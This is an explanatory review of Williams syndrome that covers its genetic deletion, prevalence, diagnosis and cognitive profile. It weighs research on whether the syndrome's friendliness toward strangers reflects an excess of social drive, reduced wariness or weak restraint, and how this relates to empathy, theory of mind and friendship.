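# Williams syndrome hypersociability as an excess of social drive

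## What is Williams syndrome, and what would an excess of social drive mean?

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition that affects the heart and blood vessels, growth, learning and behaviour. It occurs when a person is missing one of the two usual copies of a short stretch of chromosome 7. Most people with it are strikingly friendly, with strangers as well as people they know. Early reports described only parts of the condition. According to GeneReviews' *Williams Syndrome*, a reference chapter for clinicians, kidney specialists and endocrinologists described infants with too much calcium in the blood, while cardiologists described a narrowed aorta. The name comes from a 1961 report by Williams and colleagues. Beuren and colleagues published another in 1962, and European doctors came to call the condition Williams-Beuren syndrome.

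### The deletion

People normally have two copies of chromosome 7, one from each parent. In Williams syndrome, one copy lacks a segment at position 7q11.23. The missing segment is 1.55 million base pairs (the paired units of DNA) long in about nine cases out of ten and 1.83 million in most of the others, according to *Williams syndrome*, a broad medical review by Kozel, Barak and colleagues (2021). It holds about 26 genes, although published counts range from 24 to 28. The other chromosome 7 is intact, so the person still has one working copy of each gene.

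This segment is easy to lose because it lies between long blocks of nearly identical DNA, called low-copy repeats, large parts of which match at more than 99% of their letters. When the body makes eggs or sperm, the two copies of each chromosome line up and exchange pieces. Each block normally pairs with its exact counterpart, but occasionally it pairs with a similar block from the other side of the segment. An exchange at that point leaves one chromosome without the segment and the other with two copies of it. A child conceived with the shortened chromosome has Williams syndrome, while a child conceived with the lengthened one has three copies of every gene in the segment and a different condition, 7q11.23 duplication syndrome.

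In the great majority of families, neither parent has the deletion. The parents' age has no known effect on the risk. About 6–7% of people carry the segment flipped end to end, which causes them no symptoms but makes a mispairing more likely. Kozel and colleagues estimate that this raises the risk about fivefold, but the chance of an affected child is still well below 0.1% per pregnancy. A person with the syndrome has a 50% chance of passing the deletion on to each child, though few adults with it have children.

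Losing one copy of a gene often does no harm, because the other copy makes enough of the product. When one copy doesn't make enough, geneticists call this haploinsufficiency. The clearest case in the deleted stretch is the gene for elastin, the protein that lets large arteries stretch and recoil. With only one working copy, arteries grow narrow and stiff. People with a fault in that gene alone develop artery disease indistinguishable from that in Williams syndrome. But no single gene accounts for the whole syndrome, and the search for the genes behind the friendliness has centred on another gene in the stretch, GTF2I.

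### Prevalence and diagnosis

The most widely cited estimate of how common Williams syndrome is, one in 7,500 births, comes from Norway. *Prevalence Estimation of Williams Syndrome* (Strømme, Bjømstad and Ramstad, 2002) drew on a study of 30,037 children and a second investigation. In a group of 30,037, that rate corresponds to four children, so one case fewer or more would have changed the estimate to about one in 10,000 or one in 6,000.

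Older estimates are lower. Van Hagen traces them to a 1980 paper, which gave one in 10,000 for Williams syndrome and the aortic narrowing combined, and a 1988 paper, which suggested at least one in 20,000. Genetics Home Reference's *Williams syndrome*, a public information page of the US National Library of Medicine, gives one in 7,500 to 18,000. Genetic screening of newborns should settle the question because it doesn't depend on a doctor noticing symptoms, but the samples are still too small. *Population prevalence and inheritance pattern of recurrent CNVs associated with neurodevelopmental disorders* covered 12,252 newborns and found no deletion at 7q11.23. If the true rate were one in 7,500, a sample of this size would have about a one in five chance of containing no cases, so the result doesn't rule out either end of the range.

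Doctors tend to suspect the syndrome from a heart murmur, slow development, high calcium, or characteristic facial features that include a broad forehead, full cheeks and a wide mouth. A genetic test then confirms it by detecting the deletion that defines the syndrome. A person without the deletion does not have Williams syndrome, even if they are very friendly. The deletion is too small to show up in a routine examination of stained chromosomes. Fluorescence in situ hybridisation detects it with a glowing probe that sticks to the stretch of DNA that is deleted in the syndrome, so a cell with the deletion shows one spot instead of the usual two. A chromosomal microarray measures the number of copies across the whole genome, so it can find the deletion even if doctors didn't suspect Williams syndrome. Most diagnoses now come from microarrays that doctors order because of developmental delay,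 intellectual disability or suspected autism.

This affects who ends up in the research. Children without obvious heart disease are diagnosed later, doctors have had particular trouble recognising the syndrome in people of African descent, and nearly all published studies describe white participants. The findings below therefore describe only the people whom clinics have identified.

### The general profile

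About 80% of people with the syndrome have some narrowing of the arteries, most often in the aorta just above the heart, and this is the main cause of serious illness and early death. Almost all children with the syndrome develop slowly. In *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the average IQ between 50 and 60, compared with 100 in the general population, and the range at 40 to 100. Kozel and colleagues report that three-quarters of older children and adults score below 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability, and that most of the others score between 70 and 79.

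People with Williams syndrome have such uneven abilities that a single IQ score summarizes them poorly. Their vocabulary for concrete things and their ability to repeat what someone has just said are better than the overall score would predict, while their drawing, handwriting and copying of block patterns are much worse. Their language skills are also uneven, and many have trouble with words for space, time and quantity, with irony and metaphor, and with noticing that they have not understood something. Listeners can therefore overestimate how much a fluent talker has understood.

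According to GeneReviews, 95% of people with Williams syndrome have a characteristic personality, whose best-known trait is overfriendliness. The US government's Genetic and Rare Diseases Information Center mentions an "extreme interest in other people". About 80% have an anxiety disorder at some point, but they mostly fear things and events, including certain loud sounds, and much less often people. About 65% meet the criteria for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and fewer than 10% of adults live independently.

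People with Williams syndrome are friendly on average, but not all of them are outgoing at every age. *Behaviour and Psychopathology in Preschool Children with William Syndrome* (Miezah, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 preschool children with the syndrome with 53 who had no developmental or psychological diagnosis. As one would expect, the children with Williams syndrome had higher rates of attention problems and emotional reactivity, but they also had higher rates of withdrawal. The group is small, and a child who is withdrawn at nursery can be outgoing in a shop.

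### Too much rather than too little

Clinicians usually describe disorders of social behaviour as deficits, such as reduced social communication in autism or a lack of concern for others in psychopathy. Williams syndrome is unusual because researchers describe it as an excess. *WBSCR Locus* (Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the deleted region in humans and dogs, describes sociability as following a bell curve across the population, with autism at the low extreme and Williams syndrome at the high one.

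Between 10% and 20% of people with Williams syndrome also meet the criteria for autism, so treating the two conditions as opposite ends of one scale may be too simple, since nobody can be at both ends. Most people with both conditions belong to a subtype called "active but odd", meaning they seek out other people but in unusual ways. A claim of excess social drive can only concern how much contact a person wants, which is evidently separate from how smoothly the contact goes.

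Researchers also use the word *hypersociability* differently. Chen and colleagues characterise it by heightened social motivation. Kozel and colleagues use it for indiscriminate approach to strangers and give "social disinhibition" as a synonym. The first usage assumes that the behaviour comes from a strong wish for company, and the second that it comes from a failure to hold back. It is safer to use *hypersociability* only for the behaviour, an unusually strong tendency to approach and engage other people, including strangers. *Social drive* can then name one possible cause, a built-in source of motivation that makes contact with others rewarding in itself, much as food is rewarding to someone who is hungry.

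"Excess" also requires a standard of comparison. At least three are possible, and a person can exceed one without exceeding the others.

The plainest sense of "excess" is statistical, meaning more social drive than the typical person has. Applying it requires a measure and a comparison group, and the choice of group matters. A seven-year-old whose development resembles a four-year-old's may seem very forward compared with other seven-year-olds but less so compared with four-year-olds. An excess in this sense is also not necessarily a fault. A good innkeeper, for example, is more sociable than most people.

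By a different standard, friendliness is excessive if the person would be better off with less of it, which depends on the surroundings as much as on the person. The same openness may bring help and company in a village where everybody knows the family, but trouble in a city where nobody does. It is also hard for an outsider to weigh the benefits against the harms. Kozel and colleagues print an interview with a 30-year-old Australian woman, whom they call Molly, who works three days a week and enjoys softball and line dancing. When asked about the good things about having Williams syndrome, she said that she makes people laugh and feel good. The hard things she described included being bullied, and she added that people do not realise "it is hard to always be happy". Friendliness can bring both kinds of experience, and it is partly for her to say whether she would want less of it.

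Under the remaining standard, behaviour is excessive if the situation, as far as the person could know it, does not call for it. Hugging a grandmother at the door is appropriate, for example, but hugging a bus driver is not. People can be more sociable than average without being excessive in this sense. Kozel and colleagues describe people with smaller deletions in the same region who are unusually forthcoming with people they know but do not approach strangers indiscriminately. Behaviour can also be excessive in this sense without harming the person. Trusting a passer-by on no grounds is excessive even though it usually does no harm, while trusting a long-standing family friend is reasonable even if the friend turns out to be a thief.

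### A hug in a shop

Suppose a six-year-old girl with Williams syndrome is standing in a supermarket queue with her father, and she hugs a man she has never met. This kind of behaviour is familiar enough that *Williams syndrome*, a page on the Australian state of Victoria's Better Health Channel, lists training in how to greet people "instead of automatically kissing and hugging" among the treatment options.

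Few six-year-olds would hug a stranger in a queue, so the hug is more than typical. It is also more than the situation warrants, since nothing about a queue calls for a hug. Whether it goes against her interests is less clear, because the man may smile and she may be pleased for the rest of the day. The worry is that she will make a habit of hugging strangers and meet the rare one who would take advantage of it.

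A hug that is excessive in any of these senses could have different causes. She may want contact more than other children do. She may want it about as much as they do but lack the wariness that keeps them at their father's side. Or her desire for contact and her wariness may both be ordinary, but she may lack restraint, the ability to hold back an action one is inclined to take.

A little arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how completely these causes can hide behind the same act. Let *D* be the pull of contact, *F* the child's fear of the stranger and *R* her restraint, and let her hug the man whenever

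*D* − *F* > *R*.

If a typical child has *D* at 4, *F* at 3 and *R* at 3, then *D* − *F* is 1, which is less than *R*, and she stays where she is. Either raising *D* to 7 or lowering *F* to 0 makes the difference 4, and she goes to the stranger. She also goes if only *R* changes, to 0, because a difference of 1 is then enough. Small changes can also add up. A child with *D* at 5, *F* at 2 and *R* at 2 hugs the stranger too, although none of those three changes would have been enough alone. Real motives surely do not subtract this neatly, and wariness and restraint may themselves depend on how much a child wants something. But the father in the queue sees the same hug in every case, and so does a researcher who counts hugs. Saying that the girl has too much social drive means that *D* is high. Evidence for that has to come from situations where a strong wish for company would lead to different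 behaviour from missing fear or weak restraint.

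## How do people with Williams syndrome respond to strangers?

In 1964, von Arnim and Engel remarked on the unusual sociability of people with Williams syndrome, but for the next three decades the evidence for it came mostly from clinicians' impressions. Systematic measurement began in the late 1990s, much of it in Ursula Bellugi's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. Her group questioned parents, watched toddlers with unfamiliar adults, and asked adolescents and adults how willing they would be to talk to people in photographs. Parents' reports and the observations of toddlers mostly agree, but the photograph ratings are much less consistent.

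### Parents' reports

*Defining the social phenotype in Williams syndrome*, a 2008 review by Järvinen-Pasley, Bellugi and colleagues, describes a questionnaire that the group wrote for parents. It covers how readily a person approaches familiar and unfamiliar people, how they behave in company, how well they remember names and faces, how eager they are to please, how much empathy they show, and how often other people approach them. The answers give an overall sociability score and separate scores for approaching strangers and familiar people. The overall score is raised by things like a good memory for names, which a person can have without wanting company, so the score for approaching strangers is closer to what *hypersociability* means.

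For *Hypersociability in Williams syndrome* (2000), Jones and colleagues gave the questionnaire to the parents of 20 young people with Williams syndrome, 20 with autism, 20 with Down syndrome and 15 with no diagnosis. The average age in each group was between 17 and 19. Parents rated the young people with Williams syndrome as the most sociable overall and those with autism as the least, with the other two groups close together in between. *Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome*, a 2012 review, includes one parent's report that a son with autism needed a prompt to say hello and avoided people when he could. Another parent described a son with Williams syndrome who was happy to meet people and asked them a lot of questions.

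Down syndrome also causes intellectual disability, at a similar average level, so comparing the two groups helps test whether intellectual disability alone makes people forward with others. Jones and colleagues found that parents rated people with Williams syndrome highest on approaching others, followed by people with Down syndrome and then typical young people. Part of the gap between Williams syndrome and typical development may therefore come with intellectual disability in general, and only the rest would be particular to Williams syndrome.

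In their 2004 paper "Everybody in the world is my friend", Doyle, Bellugi and colleagues used the same questionnaire with younger children who had Williams syndrome, Down syndrome or no diagnosis. The researchers divided the children into three age bands, roughly 1 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 13. In every band, parents rated the children with Williams syndrome higher than typical children on both overall sociability and approaching strangers. The children with Williams syndrome also scored higher than those with Down syndrome, except that in the oldest band the two groups did not differ reliably in approaching strangers.

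That exception is awkward, since approaching strangers is the behaviour people most associate with the syndrome. Children with Down syndrome may grow bolder with age, children with Williams syndrome may grow more careful, or the oldest band may have had too few children to reveal a difference. Each band contained different children, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. Jones and colleagues did find a difference between the two syndromes in the late teens, but on a score that covered both strangers and familiar people. By 2008 the Salk group had ratings of more than 200 people with Williams syndrome aged 1 to 52. On average, they still scored higher for approaching strangers than typical people or people with autism or Down syndrome, but nobody had followed the same people from infancy to adulthood.

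Parents' reports may be biased because parents know the diagnosis and have probably heard that people with Williams syndrome are friendly. A parent who worries about exploitation may also remember the one time a child wandered off with a stranger better than the many times the child stayed put. Klein-Tasman and Mervis (2003) also relied on parents who knew the diagnosis, but gave them two general questionnaires about temperament and personality rather than one designed around the syndrome. Children with Williams syndrome were less shy and more gregarious than children with other developmental disabilities, and also more tense and anxious.

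### Infants, toddlers and schoolchildren

In a 2003 study using direct observation, Mervis and colleagues reported that infants and toddlers with Williams syndrome stared intently into strangers' faces, while children with other developmental conditions did not.

The Salk group saw something similar while trying to measure frustration. In one task from a standard temperament test, an experimenter puts an attractive toy behind a plastic barrier and watches how a toddler reacts. Many typical toddlers grabbed the barrier. Toddlers with Williams syndrome tended to look at the experimenter instead, gazing into her eyes, smiling or trying to start an interaction, and the researchers could not collect the data they wanted from many of them. This is suggestive, but a toddler might look at the experimenter for other reasons. The toddler may want help reaching the toy, or may find it dull and look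 at whatever else is in the room.

Doyle and colleagues compared eight toddlers with Williams syndrome to eight with Down syndrome, which also slows development. The children, all around three years old, played freely with a parent and an adult they had not met. The researchers recorded where each child looked, how close the child stayed to each adult, and whether the child was involved with a person, a toy or both. The toddlers with Williams syndrome spent more time close to the unfamiliar adult, and more of their time in social activity, than the toddlers with Down syndrome did. When the toddlers with Williams syndrome brought a toy into play with the unfamiliar adult, they soon dropped it and attended only to the adult, as if they had used the toy to get attention.

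The toddlers with Williams syndrome also made more eye contact with the new adult than with their own parent, whereas the toddlers with Down syndrome showed no reliable difference. Eight children per group are too few to show that a preference for strangers is unique to Williams syndrome, because a difference can be statistically reliable in one small group and not in another even when the groups hardly differ. The children may also have looked at the new adult more because she was new. The researchers presented these results at a conference.

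The attraction to faces may not extend to every part of the face. Frick, Brocki and colleagues (2023) used eye tracking to compare the gaze of 37 people with Williams syndrome, aged 9 to 53, with that of 167 typical people. Typical children and adults turn to another person's eyes faster and more often than to the mouth, and this tendency was weaker in Williams syndrome. The participants were much older than the staring toddlers, and how readily people turn to the eyes is different from how long they look at them. Still, the result is a reason not to describe the syndrome simply as an attraction to eyes.

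Some of the best evidence from older children comes from storytelling. Losh, Bellugi and colleagues asked 30 schoolchildren with Williams syndrome, and 30 typical children of the same ages and sexes, to tell the story of a wordless picture book. The children with Williams syndrome used more evaluative language, which includes emphatic words, sound effects, characters' voices and remarks about how characters feel. Some also used exclamations to catch the listener's attention. Language ability cannot explain the difference, because the children with Williams syndrome made more grammatical errors than the typical children. The researchers counted the devices in transcripts, so the result does not depend on a parent's opinion. It shows an effort to engage a listener who is already there, but the task did not test whether the children would approach a stranger.

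### The approachability task

Adolphs, Tranel and Damasio devised the main laboratory measure in the 1990s to study people with damage to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in detecting threat and judging what matters, including in faces. *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* (Staniloiu, Borsutzky and colleagues, 2013) describes the version that Bellugi's group used. Participants view 42 black-and-white photographs of unfamiliar adults, one at a time. Typical raters had judged 21 of these people to be among the most approachable in a larger set and the other 21 to be among the least. Participants imagine meeting each person on the street and rate how much they would like to walk up and start a conversation, from −2 (very unwilling) to +2 (very willing). The researchers average the ratings separately for the two sets of faces.

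Both averages matter because they can vary independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical person gives the approachable faces an average of +0.5 and the unapproachable ones −1. Someone who gives them +1.5 and 0 is one point more willing to talk to everyone, but tells the two sets apart as well as the typical person does. Someone who gives them +1.5 and −1.5 is as willing as the first person to talk to the approachable faces but distinguishes more strongly between the sets, so only the first person treats strangers in general as friends.

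Bellugi, Adolphs and colleagues (1999), in *Towards the neural basis for hypersociability in a genetic syndrome*, reported the first experiment on social behaviour in Williams syndrome. They compared 26 people with the syndrome, whose average age was 23.6, with 26 typical people of the same age and 26 people of the same mental age (the age at which a typical person would do about as well on ability tests). The people with Williams syndrome gave higher approachability ratings than both comparison groups, to approachable and unapproachable faces alike. The two comparison groups gave similar ratings, so low ability alone does not seem to raise them.

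Later studies have not reproduced the whole pattern. Frigerio and colleagues, in *Is everybody always my friend?* (2006), used faces with clear expressions. People with Williams syndrome rated happy faces higher for approachability than the comparison group did, and rated the less approachable faces lower. On this measure, they discriminated between strangers more sharply than the comparison group did. However, people who tend to favour the two ends of any rating scale would produce the same pattern without having stronger feelings about anybody.

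Little, Riby and colleagues cite Porter, Coltheart and Langdon (2007) in *Heterogeneity of Social Approach Behaviour in Williams syndrome* as further evidence that people with the syndrome can tell approachable from unapproachable faces. By 2008 the Salk group itself acknowledged that nobody had replicated the raised ratings for unapproachable faces. But Martens and colleagues later found that people with Williams syndrome were more willing than others to approach people whose faces looked untrustworthy.

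The choice of photographs may explain some of the disagreement. An angry expression is an easy cue, and parents and teachers can teach a child to stay away from angry people. There is no such rule for a face that merely looks a little shifty. If this explained all of the disagreement, people with Williams syndrome should stand out most when faces have no clear expression, but Shore, Ng and colleagues (2017) did not find this in *Abnormalities in early visual processes are linked to hypersociability*. They showed 20 adults with the syndrome and 21 typical adults 100 neutral faces, half of which earlier raters had found relatively trustworthy and half relatively untrustworthy. For each face, participants answered yes, maybe or no to the question "Would you want to talk to this person?" The researchers expected the adults with Williams syndrome to be more trusting, but the groups did not differ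 reliably in how approachable they found the faces (p = .52, so chance alone could easily have produced a gap as large as the one they saw). With samples this small, the study could have missed a modest difference, but probably not a dramatic one.

On balance, people with Williams syndrome often give unusually high ratings to strangers who look happy or friendly. The evidence that they also rate unfriendly-looking strangers highly is much weaker.

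### From the photograph to the street

People rating photographs don't interact with the strangers shown, and they can say they would talk to someone without having to do it. Their ratings may therefore not match how they behave with strangers in person, and there is little evidence on whether they do.

In *Affiliative behavior in Williams syndrome* (2010), Järvinen-Pasley and colleagues asked participants to rate how approachable strangers' faces looked, and asked parents or others how sociable each participant was in daily life. On average, participants with Williams syndrome rated the faces as more approachable than typical people did, and were described as more sociable. These averages don't show whether the people who gave the highest ratings were also the ones who approached strangers most.

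Within the Williams syndrome group, the people most willing to approach the faces also tended to be worse at recognising emotions. The researchers proposed that misreading faces contributes to friendliness in real life, but their evidence was not statistically significant. They compared the group only with typical people, so they could not separate the effects of the syndrome from those of intellectual disability in general.

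In the study by Shore and colleagues, adults with Williams syndrome rated the photographs much as typical adults did, but they scored higher on the Salk sociability questionnaire, averaging 5.31 against 4.38. The two methods gave different results for largely the same people. Either the questionnaire exaggerates the difference or the photograph ratings miss it, and the observations of toddlers make the second more likely.

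A 2014 study by Fisher, Mello and Dykens is the most direct test of what adults with Williams syndrome say about themselves. According to the National Elf Service's summary for professionals, *Social approachability behaviour of adults with Williams syndrome tested in observational study*, the researchers asked 30 people with Williams syndrome, aged 16 to 50, whether they would go up and talk to various kinds of stranger, and asked a parent of each person matching questions. They then watched the participants at a restaurant with dinner and dancing, recording what each person did in 30-second intervals.

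In the interviews, 90% of the participants said they would approach a happy stranger, 13% said they would approach one who showed no emotion, and nobody said they would approach an angry one. These answers fit what Frigerio and colleagues found with photographs. But at the restaurant, participants approached about three strangers on average, whether or not they had said they would approach strangers. Their parents' predictions were more accurate. The nine participants whose parents had predicted they would approach strangers approached 4.67 on average, compared with 2.33 for the seventeen whose parents had predicted they would not.

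The researchers suggested that many adults with Williams syndrome have learned that they should not talk to strangers. That would help to explain why the interviews were such a poor guide to how people act, since a person can recite the rule without following it. The photograph task could have the same problem because it also relies on what people say about themselves, although Fisher and colleagues did not use photographs.

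Their result supports using parents' reports to distinguish more outgoing people with the syndrome from less outgoing ones. It doesn't show whether three strangers in an evening is a lot, because everyone they observed had Williams syndrome. Some typical adults would talk to more than three strangers at a dinner dance without seeming odd. Direct evidence of unusual behaviour towards strangers is strongest for very young children, while the evidence for adults comes mainly from the accounts of people who know them.

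### Differences between people

Approachability ratings vary widely among people with Williams syndrome. Little and colleagues gave a 20-photograph version of the approachability task to 25 children with Williams syndrome aged 6 to 15, using a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("yes, definitely"). The average was 3.05, equivalent to +1.05 on the scale from −2 to +2. Individual children's averages ranged from 1.9, which is close to neutral, to 4. A child with an average of 4 must have answered "yes, definitely" to every photograph, including those chosen because typical people found them unapproachable. Porter and colleagues and the Salk group also found much wider variation among people with Williams syndrome than among typical people, whose ratings were fairly uniform.

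Little and colleagues then used a statistical method to sort the children into four groups by the similarity of their scores. The group most willing to approach strangers contained only four children, who also had the lowest IQs and the weakest restraint. Intellectual disability may therefore explain some of the differences among people with Williams syndrome, even if it does not explain how they differ from typically developing people. The study included only 25 children, so another sample might well divide differently.

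The questionnaire scores in the study by Shore and colleagues give a rough idea of how much people with Williams syndrome overlap with everybody else. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores tend to lie from the average, was 1.32 in the Williams syndrome group and 0.91 in the typical group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen typical adult would score as more sociable than a randomly chosen adult with the syndrome about 28% of the time. This is an approximation based on 18 people with the syndrome and 15 without, but it is compatible with a clear difference between the averages.

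People with the syndrome also differ in how they approach others. *Symptoms of autism in Williams syndrome*, a 2024 comparison with people who have autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, found that adolescents and adults with Williams syndrome made frequent social overtures and typically smiled and made eye contact. Most made these overtures in an unusual way, however, and 12.5% met the criteria for autism. A score for approaching strangers might miss such differences in manner, so a person who starts a conversation with everyone at a bus stop might score the same as one who asks each of them the same question about their car.

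## Does wanting company bring understanding, empathy and friendship?

People use the word "friendly" for seeking contact, reading feelings, understanding thoughts and acting for someone's good, but these are different things. Someone who asks everyone at a bus stop about their car is clearly seeking contact. She may or may not notice that one of them is upset, realise that another thinks she is teasing him, or help a third with a heavy bag. A strong social drive would directly explain only why she seeks contact. It might also improve the other three abilities, because a child who is always with people gets a lot of practice, but only tests can show whether it does.

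Parents' ratings suggest that people with Williams syndrome can want company and still have trouble understanding others. *Symptoms of autism in Williams syndrome* reports a questionnaire about social difficulties, filled in by the parents of 24 people with the syndrome, aged 9 to 53. The general population averages 50, and scores of 60 or more suggest a problem. The group averaged 52 for social motivation but 62 for social cognition, or making sense of other people. Because the questionnaire measures difficulties, the 52 shows only that parents saw no lack of social motivation, not that it was unusually strong.

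### Two parts of understanding other people

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. In the 1990s some psychologists suspected that people with Williams syndrome might be good at this despite their intellectual disability. If so, the brain might have a separate system for understanding people, which could work well even when general reasoning did not. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues tested the idea in *Is there a social module?* (1995). Most of their participants with Williams syndrome passed the tests, and the researchers called theory of mind an "islet of relatively preserved ability".

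The usual test concerns false beliefs. For example, a child hears that a girl puts her chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and her brother then moves it to a cupboard. A child who understands that people can be wrong will say that the girl will look in the drawer. Most typical children can do this by about age five. In a harder version, the second-order task, the child has to say what one character thinks another believes.

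The participants in the 1995 study were between 9 and 23 years old, so many were far older than the children these tasks were designed for. Plesa Skwerer, Verbalis and colleagues (2006), in *Social-perceptual abilities in adolescents and adults with Williams syndrome*, also object that the tasks depended heavily on language, a relative strength in the syndrome, and that the study lacked a suitable comparison group. Sullivan and Tager-Flusberg (1999), in *Second-Order Belief Attribution in Williams Syndrome*, compared children with Williams syndrome on a second-order task with two suitable groups of similar age, IQ and language ability. One group had Prader-Willi syndrome, another genetic condition that affects development, and the other had intellectual disability with no specific diagnosis. The children with Williams syndrome did not differ reliably from either group.

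Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan (2000), in *A componential view of theory of mind*, proposed that theory of mind has two parts. People use the perceptual part to read a state of mind directly from a face, voice or posture. They use the reasoning part, which the paper calls social-cognitive, to work out what someone believes from what that person has seen or heard, and this part relies on language and memory. For example, you use the perceptual part to see that a friend is annoyed, and the reasoning part to work out that she is annoyed because she thinks you forgot her birthday. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan argued that people with Williams syndrome keep the perceptual part but have trouble with the reasoning part. This was an attractive explanation of how someone could seem so responsive to other people and still misunderstand them.

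Later work supports the earlier claim about reasoning. Porter, Coltheart and Langdon (2008), in *Theory of Mind in Williams Syndrome Assessed Using a Nonverbal Task*, asked people to put pictures in an order that told a story. Some stories made sense only if a character had a false belief, while others depended on pretence, an intention or physical cause and effect. The task used no words, so participants could not rely on their vocabulary. The group with Williams syndrome had a specific difficulty with false belief, but only some of its members had it, so it would be wrong to say that people with the syndrome in general cannot understand that others may be mistaken.

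### Reading feelings from faces

The evidence for a preserved perceptual part came largely from a 1998 study that used the Eyes Test. Participants look at photographs of only the area around a person's eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind. Thirteen adults with Williams syndrome did better than adults with Prader-Willi syndrome, and about half of them did as well as typical adults. But each photograph came with only two words, often opposites such as "friendly" and "unfriendly", so participants would get about half the answers right by guessing and would do well if they could just tell pleasant from unpleasant. Prader-Willi syndrome may also cause particular problems with reading emotions, which would make the Williams syndrome group look better by comparison.

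Plesa Skwerer, Tager-Flusberg and colleagues used a harder version of the test and larger groups. They tested 43 adolescents and adults with Williams syndrome, 39 people of similar age, IQ and vocabulary who had other learning or intellectual disabilities, and 46 typical people. Participants saw each of 32 photographs twice, with a different wrong answer each time, and scored a point only if they chose the right word both times. Someone guessing would score about 8 out of 32. The group with Williams syndrome averaged 16.1, the group with other disabilities 15.3 and the typical group 24.0.

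Interpreting a still photograph of someone's eyes is an unusual task, so the researchers also used colour video. They showed 56 five-second clips of actors' faces to 37 people with Williams syndrome, 32 with other disabilities and 38 typical people. Most of the participants had not done the Eyes Test. They named the emotion in their own words or chose from a list. People with Williams syndrome were right 70% of the time, compared with 72% for the group with other disabilities and 85% for the typical group. Nearly everyone recognised happiness. The group with Williams syndrome also named sadness and anger about as well as typical people did, but recognised fear only 42% of the time, compared with 65% for the typical group.

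The largest gap involved faces with no particular emotion. Typical participants correctly called them neutral in 87% of cases, and participants with Williams syndrome in 54%. This doesn't show that people with the syndrome see friendliness in blank faces, because the researchers did not report which emotions participants saw there, and the group with other disabilities did about as badly, at 55%.

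These results count against the idea that Williams syndrome spares the perceptual part of theory of mind, at least if "spares" means that people with the syndrome read feelings better than others with a similar IQ. *Pragmatic skills in people with Williams syndrome*, a paper on how families view their relatives' use of language, still links the relatives' difficulties more closely to reasoning than to perception. The 2006 experiments deserve more weight than the 1998 study behind that view, because they had larger groups and a better comparison.

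People with Williams syndrome still deal with faces in a distinctive way. On a separate test of face recognition, they did almost as well as typical people and clearly better than the group with other disabilities. Those who did well on it also tended to do better on the Eyes Test, while their IQ made little difference. In the group with other disabilities, Eyes Test scores were related to IQ instead. Plesa Skwerer and colleagues suggest that people with Williams syndrome rely more on skills specific to faces, and others with intellectual disability more on general reasoning. If that is right, an interest in faces may change how someone reads an expression without making the reading more accurate.

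Individual scores also varied widely. Scores on the Eyes Test ranged from 9, about what guessing would give, to 28, well above the typical average. About 30% of people with Williams syndrome scored within the typical range on that test, and 57% did so with the videos.

### Sharing feelings and offering comfort

A person can recognise that someone is sad without feeling sad too, and can feel sad without trying to help. Parents and researchers often describe people with Williams syndrome as unusually empathic, but they are judging mostly from behaviour. Suppose a woman is crying on a train. Several passengers may feel sorry for her but look away because she is a stranger. A young man with Williams syndrome sits down beside her and asks what is wrong. He looks like the most empathic person in the carriage, although he may feel no more for her than the others do.

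In the Swedish study of autism symptoms, interviewers asked parents about specific behaviours in early childhood. According to the parents, offering comfort and offering to share had each been difficult to some degree for more than 40% of the people with Williams syndrome. Difficulties with sharing had become less common by adolescence or adulthood. These are parents' memories, sometimes from decades earlier, and the study had no comparison group with a similar level of intellectual disability. A child who does not offer comfort may also care but not realise that someone needs it.

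Animal experiments can separate sharing a feeling from approaching someone. In *Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models*, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied two strains of mice, each missing one copy of a different half of the DNA region corresponding to the human deletion. An observer mouse watched another mouse receive repeated electric foot shocks. Observers often freeze in fear without being shocked themselves, and the time they spend frozen measures how much of the other mouse's fear they share. A day later, the researchers tested whether the observers still froze in the same setting.

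Neither strain differed reliably from its normal littermates on either day. The researchers compared 12 mice with 15 littermates in one strain, and 12 with 9 in the other. They also tested mice that lacked both copies of one of four genes from the stretch, and again found no reliable difference. These groups had 5 to 11 mice each, compared with 7 to 10 normal littermates.

Mice often groom or press against a companion that has just been through something stressful. So and colleagues then put mice from both strains with partners that had received shocks, and measured how long the mice comforted them in these ways. They compared 13 mice with 11 littermates in one strain and 10 with 7 in the other, and neither strain gave reliably more or less comfort than its littermates did.

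Other researchers had already found that one of these strains, which is missing a copy of the mouse version of GTF2I, is unusually sociable. If greater interest in company automatically brought greater sensitivity to others' fear, that strain should have frozen more. But with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only large differences, a little more than one standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate increase in empathy. No mouse in the study had the whole deletion, and the researchers acknowledge that empathy might change only when all the genes are affected together. Catching another animal's fear is also only a small part of what people mean by empathy.

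The researchers suggest that people with Williams syndrome may seem more empathic because they are less socially inhibited, not because the brain mechanisms of empathy have changed. On this view, the young man on the train feels what the other passengers feel but does not hold back. This fits the results, but the experiments did not measure inhibition, and a stronger wish for company could lead to the same behaviour, as it could with the girl's hug in the supermarket. The mouse results support the narrower conclusion that being drawn to others need not come with a heightened response to their distress.

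### Making and keeping friends

People with Williams syndrome want company, but that is not enough to make friends. In 1998, Davies, Udwin and Howlin interviewed the parents of 62 adults with the syndrome. The parents reported that 98% of these adults had substantial difficulty making and keeping friends, and that two-thirds were socially isolated.

For *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* (2022), Gillooly, Riby and colleagues visited 21 British families with a child aged 7 to 16 and interviewed the parents, along with 20 of the children. Eight parents said their child had trouble keeping friends. Ten said their child rarely or never met other children to play outside school. Three said their child considered someone a best friend who did not feel the same way. One 14-year-old girl counted among her best friends both children she had known since primary school and people she had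 met five minutes earlier.

Some of the difficulty came from the same forwardness that makes these children seem friendly. Nine parents described problems with self-control, such as hugging too tightly or standing too close, and six worried that this overwhelmed other children. One girl sent a friend the same greeting about 15 times, a minute apart, while waiting for an answer. Many of these problems grew with age. As other children began to take buses and go swimming without their parents, those with Williams syndrome still needed an adult with them. Five parents said that typically developing friends had taken on a caring role, and one described her daughter's friend as "more of a carer than a friend".

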